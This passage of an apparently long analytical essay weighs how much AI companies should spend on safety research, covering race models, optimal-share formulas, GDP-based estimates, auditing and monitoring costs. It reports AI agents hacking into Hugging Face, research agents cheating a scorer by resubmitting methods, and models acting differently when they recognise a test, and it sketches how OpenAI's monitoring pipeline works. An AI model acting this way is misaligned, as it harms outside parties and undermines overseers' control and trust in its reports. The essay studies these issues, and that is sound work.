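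If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* on average, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also gives up *ε*/*n*, because it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

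or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and therefore less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three levels of information give the following disaster probabilities when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| | Teams know nothing about capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
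|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capability adds danger in this model because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public and *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

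These results depend on strong assumptions: teams choose once and can't react to each other, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and any reduction in safety makes a team faster. The result about information is the least certain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which public knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting safety almost guarantees victory.

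*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When companies can watch and respond to each other, openness therefore looks more helpful than it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The effect of the number of firms has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of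 the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. This result assumes that being first is enormously valuable.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 60% chance of earning 100 for the company that builds it and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 200, whether or not it took part. The company that builds AGI then expects 60 − 80 = −20. A company that stays out while its rival builds it expects −80. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 30 − 80 = −50. So it joins, although both companies would be better off at 0 if neither raced.

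Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the invented example, each company would race if the other did, but not otherwise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing, in which competition can make companies deploy as fast as possible even at an expected loss.

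Fudenberg and Koh show that even companies that care only about profit do not always race. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily over time. If the hazard is low, the companies race. If it is high, the only stable strategy is to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. But the companies cannot affect how fast the threshold rises, so the model explains when they would slow capability development but not how much they would spend on safety.

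*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the problem comes from the externality and how much from the contest to be first. In the main scenario, three companies each put half their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to 4.1%. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If the probability of catastrophe without the limit is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%.

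These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would put half their compute into capability research, which partly builds in the conclusion that the contest matters a great deal. The companies in his model also ignore harm to everyone else, so even the common limit may not be strict enough for society.

Researchers disagree about whether one careful company can start to improve matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule.

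*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little evidence from human participants. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Managers with lawyers, investors and months to decide may behave differently, but the result suggests that a company's safety decisions could depend on its position in the race as well as its attitude to risk.

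### What buyers already pay for

The counterargument is that unsafe products sell badly. Trout gives the example of models that present invented claims as fact and so are hard to use in core banking work. A company that solved this problem would win customers, so competition encourages research on it. Jensen and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

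Accidents that harm outsiders can also hurt the company that causes them. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive said that the company had to pause model training after its agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Competition may even make companies too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free.

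The market rewards safety work most when failures are frequent, happen soon and hurt the buyer. This includes much of the work to make models reliable, get them to follow customers' instructions and protect customers' data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the way a company makes money from AI can raise or lower the demand for safety and security. A company that sells to hospitals probably faces more demand for reliability than one that sells entertainment.

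Companies gain less from preventing misuse. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the company's customers, but safeguards that block too many harmless requests will annoy its customers. Concern for reputation gives companies some further incentive to prevent misuse. However, a major AI accident, which Trout compares to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has an incentive to leave some of the work of protecting it to others.

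Buyers do the least to encourage research on keeping control of future, more capable models. The failures it would prevent are rare or have not happened yet, and rivals could copy much of what it discovers. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer said "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, though the effect of a wording change is weak evidence for that.

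### More spending, but how much?

If catastrophic risk is substantial and research can reduce it, companies will probably spend less on preventing it than would be best for everyone unless they face outside pressure. This argument is strongest for misuse and loss of control, and weak for reliability work that customers already reward. It supports pushing companies to spend more than they would choose, but it doesn't justify any particular ratio, such as one third or one to one.

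The right amount depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra work would help. The invented company's $2 billion programme was well worth its cost to society because it halved a 1% risk. If the risk were 0.1%, halving it would prevent $500 million of expected damage, which is less than the programme's cost. Critics who think the warnings exaggerate the danger can therefore accept the arguments about outsiders and rivals and still oppose a large increase. Charles Jones uses a cost-benefit model to estimate the right amount by putting numbers on the risk and the benefit of extra work.

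A high safety share may also leave much of the danger in place if companies keep racing. In Gan's main scenario, requiring every company to use 25% of its total compute for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

Nor does a constant ratio guarantee constant safety as companies grow. In Jensen and colleagues' model, racing developers buy compute and split it between performance, *X*<sub>p</sub>, and safety, *X*<sub>s</sub>. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

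*X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*θβ*</sup>,

where *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its ratio stays the same, but its odds of avoiding disaster improve only if *α* is larger than *θβ*. Jensen and colleagues checked their main results numerically at many settings and did not prove them in general, but this one follows directly from the formula.

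Nobody knows the value of *θ*. If it is zero, capability growth does not make safety harder, and a constant ratio becomes more protective as spending rises. If *α* and *β* are equal and *θ* is 2, safety compute has to quadruple each time performance compute doubles to keep the same odds. A company that starts with a ratio of 1 to 16 would then need a ratio of 1 to 8 after one doubling.

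## Is an equal split the right amount?

A fixed ratio may stop being enough as models improve, but one half or one third could still be the right share for a company to spend on safety today. The right share depends on how much a little more safety research would add compared with a little more capability research.

### When one half is the best share

Suppose a company has a fixed research budget to divide between safety research, *S*, and capability research, *C*, and the value of its research to society is

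*V* = *S*<sup>*a*</sup> × *C*<sup>*b*</sup>.

The exponents *a* and *b* are positive numbers that measure how strongly the value responds to each kind of research. If *a* is 0.25, for example, doubling safety research raises the value by 19%. The formula multiplies the two kinds because each is worth more when there is more of the other. A model is of little use unless it is both capable and safe enough to trust.

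Moving a small unit of the budget from capability to safety adds about *aV*/*S* to the value and takes away about *bV*/*C*. The company should keep moving resources until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *S*/*C* = *a*/*b*. Safety's share of the budget is then

*S* / (*S* + *C*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A safety share of one half is therefore best only if *a* equals *b*, and one third is best only if *b* is twice *a*. The size of the budget makes no difference. Anthropic's 6% would be best if *b* were about 16 times *a*, assuming the rest of its research compute goes to capability.

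If *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.75, value responds three times as strongly to capability research as to safety research, and the best safety share for society is one quarter. A company that considers only its own profit would choose less. If it captures a fifth of the benefit of its safety research, it acts as if *a* were 0.05 and chooses a share of 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. This is close to Anthropic's figure because of the numbers chosen for the example.

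Missing the best share by a little only slightly reduces the value of the company's research. The table gives that value as a percentage of the highest possible with the same budget.

| Safety share of research | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 47% | 83% |
| One quarter | 87% | 100% |
| One third | 94% | 98% |
| One half | 100% | 88% |

Going from 6% to one third almost doubles the value in the equal case but adds less than a fifth in the unequal one. One third is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which case is right, because it loses at most 6% of the possible value in either, while one half could lose 12%.

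Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about the division of compute, but nobody has measured *a* and *b* for compute or for money. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened does not appear in any company's accounts. The formula may also be wrong, because it assumes that more capability research always adds value. That is false if the extra capability increases the danger more than the benefits.

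### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and calculates how much society should spend to make it less likely to kill everyone. He bases the amount on what safety is worth to the people whose lives are at risk.

He starts with the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is about the value US agencies use.

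At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it would be between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

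People should pay the full $100,000 only if the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a term for how well the spending works. If *s* is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk, the best amount satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes *v* about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8% of GDP.

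He then uses a fuller model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People care only about their own lives. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He also varies one assumption at a time:

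| Assumption (baseline in brackets) | Lower value | Best share of GDP per year | Higher value | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that which a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
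| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

The best amount to spend on safety can rise or fall as that spending becomes more effective. If it achieves little, society should not spend much on it, but if it works very well, a smaller sum is enough. A critic who says that safety research is ineffective and an optimist who says that it is cheap could both argue for a lower budget.

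Jones also modestly extends the model to include concern for future generations. It counts as many future people as there are people alive now, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a present-day adult. This triples the value at stake and raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Finally, he ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With modest altruism, the average was 18.4%, and the best amount was zero in only 15% of the simulations. With risks of up to 10% and no altruism, the average was 20.7%.

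### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

A standard result from information security points to the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's finding that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit holds for the kind of risk curve Jones uses. With a 1% risk and a $10 million life, the expected loss is $100,000 per person, so the best total should be no more than $37,000. (The 37% happens to be close to one third, but it is a ceiling, and a share of the expected loss rather than of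 a research budget.)

The mismatch appears to arise because Jones treats the ten years of spending as one period but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes a life look ten times too valuable relative to the spending. With both in the same units and his other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero. It is just under 3% of GDP a year with modest altruism, and about 8% without altruism if the risk is 5% instead of 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

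The case for large spending therefore still holds for people who accept the surveyed researchers' risk estimates, but it is much weaker than the paper suggests for those who put the risk at 1% or less. The simulation averages would also fall.

In slides from August 2025, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. That is about $280 per person a year, or $2,800 over ten years. At $10 million per life, the ten-year total is worth paying if it lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.97%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he again recommended at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, but said he could not give the exact right number.

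Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, they find. But they compare a risky future with one that has no such risk, so their figure is the value of complete safety. It does not show how much a government should pay for research that might remove a tenth of the risk.

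None of these calculations produces a matching ratio. Jones's model doesn't include capability spending, so it can't be used to work out how a company should divide its research. It produces a sum for a whole society to spend, which could come from taxes, including the tax on AI chips he suggests. The money could also pay for things other than research, since his slides raise slowing down and focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible ways to reduce the risk.

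The difference in scale is also large. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, half of its spending on training, research and internal use would provide about $6 billion a year for safety, or 2% of the $310 billion. A much larger company could spend as much on safety with a much lower ratio.

### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. This is a guess, which he acknowledges by trying values from 0% to 99%. No experiment has measured how much a safety programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether a method makes a model lie less often on a test, but to estimate how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, they would need a theory of how catastrophes would happen, and experts disagree about that.

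The first few billion dollars might do far more than the same amount spent later. If the easiest projects are unfunded today, an average over a whole year's GDP is a poor guide to their value. This favours a substantial increase from the present level, since a reduction in risk of only 0.03 percentage points would justify Jones's $100 billion a year. It doesn't help choose between a third and a half, because a company spending that much on safety would already have funded its easiest projects.

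### Could the field use the money?

Worthwhile projects also need people to run them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people were doing technical AI safety work in 2025 and another 500 were working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would take nine years to grow 5.6-fold, which is how much Anthropic would have to increase its safety compute to reach one third of its research compute without increasing the total.

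The true number is probably higher. The author estimated the staff at organisations known for AI safety, and a commenter objected that this leaves out many university researchers who work on safety outside such organisations. The post counts 40 people at Anthropic. A broader count, used in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), found 119 in March 2026. Another commenter, however, thought the non-technical figure was too high for some groups, including his own, where perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed did relevant work.

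The shortage is also greater among experienced researchers than junior ones. Fellowships bring many junior researchers into the field, but there are few experienced ones to supervise them. A company can't quickly fix this by doubling its budget, because researchers need years to gain that experience.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how quickly the field could use new donations. In the main scenario, share sales by Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation raise the money available from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year. The field doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends on uncertain share prices and his assumptions about how fast organisations can grow.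 It also concerns donations, whereas a frontier developer already has research managers, computing infrastructure and engineers it could move to safety work.

A company can also spend on chips instead of people, but that helps only if safety researchers have useful experiments they lack the compute to run, or if AI can do some of the research.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Anthropic has tested the second possibility. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, examined whether Claude could help supervise AI systems more capable than people. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on ten known problems, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of its three authors were affiliated with Anthropic.

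For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several safety tests and rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again. The researchers hid one safety test for each problem from the agents, to check whether the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not optimised for.

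According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their best methods improved the score on all ten hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average.

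The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their performance, which is more informative for the staffing question. At least for problems like these, experienced people may not need to choose the direction of each study.

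The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than paying one person for eight hours, although this leaves out the chips used to train and test the small models. At that price, a company would struggle to spend a third of its research budget on such studies. To spend that much, it would need larger experiments, such as looking for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for several days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such problems, and worry that safety could fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

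The study also depended on having a good test for each problem, and nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could repeat the same hidden mistake, and their human supervisors could become confident in a system that is not safe. This could happen even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone.

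A monitor caught some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. That rate is low, but these agents made little effort to hide what they were doing. People would still have to choose the problems, design the tests and investigate suspicious results, so automation moves the staff shortage to those jobs rather than ending it. AI speeds up capability research too, so cheaper safety research does not by itself mean that safety should get a larger share of spending.

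### When safer models encourage bigger risks

Developers may offset some of the benefit of safety research by taking more risks as AI becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of AI competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which this happens.

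In the model, a developer can build a more capable system if it accepts a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at each level of capability, but it also lets the developer aim for a higher level. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with a capability score of 100 has a 10% risk of disaster, that the risk rises in proportion to the score, and that a breakthrough halves the risk at every score. If the developer keeps its score at 100, the risk falls to 5%. If competition pushes the score to 200, the risk returns to 10%. If a chip shortage limits the score to 120, the risk is 6%, and most of the benefit remains.

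The effect of a safety breakthrough therefore depends on whether ability or caution was limiting the developer. A company that already builds the most capable system it can is unable to push further, so safety research has its full effect on risk. A company that holds back out of caution may respond to a small improvement by pushing further, and only a large improvement is sure to make the world safer. In rare cases the risk can rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely outside the model. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses the same trade-off in a model of two rival states, whose willingness to cut corners also depends on their relative knowledge and how hostile they are to each other.

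People disagree about whether AI companies now show this kind of restraint. A commenter on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* said that risk compensation needs "meaningful restraint" and did not see developers holding back much. If the commenter is right, safety work reduces risk without much of the gain being lost to extra risk-taking. But OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that safety concerns do sometimes slow developers down. In that case, better safety methods could shorten such pauses.

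There is a little experimental evidence that people do not respond much to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk to themselves was 60% as when it was 90% (the difference was not statistically significant). But both risks are very high, so the result may not apply to a company whose researchers have cut a risk from 2% to 1%.

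Risk compensation can reduce the best safety share in the formula from the start of this section. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6, the best share is one third. If developers' responses cancel half of the effect of safety research, *a* falls to 0.15 and the best share falls to one fifth. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss, because society also gets more capable models in exchange for the extra risk. A spending ratio would not prevent risk compensation, since a company could keep its ratio at one to one while releasing models it would previously have considered too dangerous.

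### The case for a round number

If nobody can calculate the best share, a simple one has practical advantages. Employees, investors and journalists can understand "half of research compute" without knowing any economics, and they can see when a company falls short. A company that promised to spend the optimal amount could lower its estimate of the risk, or of what safety research achieves, then spend less and say it had kept its promise.

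A round number is also hard to negotiate down. Someone who proposes 43% has no good reason to refuse 40%, and then 35%. Equal amounts are a natural place to stop, because anyone who proposes less for safety has to justify putting capability ahead. One third lacks that symmetry, but scientists from several countries have already agreed on it in joint statements, which makes it somewhat hard to negotiate down too.

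The argument that a round number is convenient works best when getting the exact number wrong does little harm. In the earlier table, moving from 6% to one third helps in both cases, but moving on to one half helps in one and hurts in the other. Convenience is therefore a good reason to propose a large increase, but a weaker reason to insist on an equal split.

A fixed target of one half is hard to bargain down, but it would also be hard to change if it proved wrong. If safety research turned out to need two thirds of the budget, companies that had met the target could claim to have done enough. A sudden jump to one half could also lead safety teams to take on weak projects while experienced supervisors are scarce. A company could avoid some of that waste by committing 10% of its research compute to safety now, 20% in a year and a third in two years. Each step would be easy to check, and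 the company would have time to find out whether its researchers could use the extra compute.

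## Can safety spending be told apart from capability spending?

Outsiders can check a promise to raise safety's share of research compute from 10% to 20% only if they can tell which research is safety research. That is harder than counting the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites earlier work showing that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one. But chip records don't show whether the people who launched the job wanted a safer or a more capable model.

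Safety research, as defined at the start, is work *meant* to reduce serious harm, but an auditor can't observe intent. Suppose two teams each use 5 units of compute to train a model to stop inventing facts. One team wants to keep the model from misleading the people who oversee it, and the other wants to sell it to banks. Their code, data and results could be identical. The company knows why each team asked for the compute and whether it would have run the experiment without a safety spending target. The auditor has to rely on a project description, and its writer has a reason to call the work safety research because that helps the company meet the target.

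AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that regulators will find the distinction very difficult to make, both for this reason and because most research will probably mix safety and capability work.

An auditor therefore needs a rule for mixed work. Anthropic's rule, which counts such work as capability research, gives a company no credit for making a useful method safer. Splitting mixed work evenly gives some credit, but it rewards teams for adding a little safety to every capability project. A third option is to count only the extra cost, so if safety measures raise a training run from 100 units to 108, 8 units count. This works well when engineers can price the safety measure separately, but badly when a single experiment serves both purposes throughout.

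### Human feedback and interpretability

To train a model on human feedback, developers have people compare its answers, then train it to give the kind people prefer. This made chatbots less likely to insult users or help with crimes, and also much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for them. The two effects are hard to separate because, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out, people prefer intelligent assistants, so rewarding the answers they like partly rewards competence.

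An auditor could divide the compute for a stage of training according to the share of examples that concern safety. If 8% of the comparisons concern dangerous requests or deception, 8% of that stage's compute would count as safety spending. This method is crude, but it would stop a company from claiming the whole stage.

Safety spending is harder to count when developers build safety into every stage. OpenAI reports that its work to make GPT-6 Astra behave as intended ranged from choosing the mix of data for initial training to grading the model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Changing the mix of data may take little compute, but it affects a training run that uses an enormous amount. Counting the whole run as safety research would overstate safety spending, so the auditor should count only the compute used to choose the data and test whether the choice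 helped.

Interpretability can start as safety research and become an engineering tool. A team might build a program to detect deceptive behavior in a model, and engineers might then use it to find out why a training run has stopped improving. The company could charge the program's development to safety and each later use to the project that uses it. But if the company would have built the program for debugging anyway, even the development cost may not count as safety spending. Records of who used the program in its first year would help show whether that was the case.

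### Theft, escapes and dangerous tests

A finished model is a set of files, and anyone who steals them can run the model and train away its safeguards. Protecting the files therefore helps to prevent misuse, but a company would protect them anyway because they were expensive to make. The AI Futures Project says that US developers are far from secure against attacks by foreign governments, so an auditor could count as a business cost the protection that any firm with equally valuable secrets would buy, and count as safety spending the extra needed to resist a government. Much of that extra would be staff time, so it would barely affect a safety share measured in compute.

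OpenAI has also worked on containing its models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it tightened the isolation of jobs that run model-written code, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also added controls so that one breach would not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. This work is plainly meant to prevent loss of control, but it was also a condition for continuing capability research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company held back some large training runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them, then restarted one on 28 August. An auditor might count such work as safety spending but not as safety *research*, since most of it applies known methods.

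Outside experts estimated that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Investigations like this can teach a company a lot about how its models fail. But if their full cost counts towards a safety spending target, a company with more accidents will appear to spend more on safety.

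Tests for dangerous capabilities can also help capability research, because testers have to get the best performance out of a model and their test problems can become training material. One could count a test as safety spending only if its result can change what the company does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The tests behind that decision should count. A test should not count if the company trains on its problems or uses the score only in advertising. An auditor could check the company's records for either use.

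### OpenAI's monitoring bill

Monitoring is the one hard case for which a developer has published a price. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. (The figure has nothing to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for safety.)

Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and visible reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a critical alert, the system calls in safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false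 alarm. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of Astra's work with tools.

OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That makes it impossible to convert the 20% into a safety share. If a company uses a fraction *m* of its research compute to run monitored models, and monitoring adds a fifth to that, then monitoring's share of the new total is

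0.2*m* / (1 + 0.2*m*).

If 30% of research compute went to running monitored models (*m* = 30%), the safety share would be 5.7%, so a company could nearly match Anthropic's reported 6% without running any safety experiments. If all research compute did, the share would be 16.7%.

Monitoring also grows with the work it covers. A company that doubles the number of its research agents has to double its monitoring too, so its ratio of safety to capability spending stays the same even if it learns nothing new about safety. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. But monitoring paid for from a research budget isn't necessarily research. Reporting monitoring and security each on its own line would let readers include or exclude either.

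### Safety scores that rise with capability

An auditor could look at whether researchers' work made models score better on safety tests, instead of judging what the researchers intended. Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can mislead, because scores on some safety tests rise with general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They repeated the comparison using training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

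| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
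| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks tracked capability about as closely as capability tests do. A company could improve those safety scores just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer who improved that score probably did so deliberately.

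The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues used two standard measures of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. A company that picked its own formula could report either a lot of progress on calibration or very little for the same models.

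The study is two years old and tested models much weaker than today's. A project may also be useful for safety even if its results correlate strongly with capability, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. But an auditor could still use their approach to subtract the part of a safety improvement that capability explains. Suppose models usually gain 5 points on a safety test for each step up a capability scale. If a new model is two steps more capable and scores 14 points higher, capability would explain 10 of those points but not the other 4.

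Recent results are harder to interpret without such a baseline. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from safety work. OpenAI also notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

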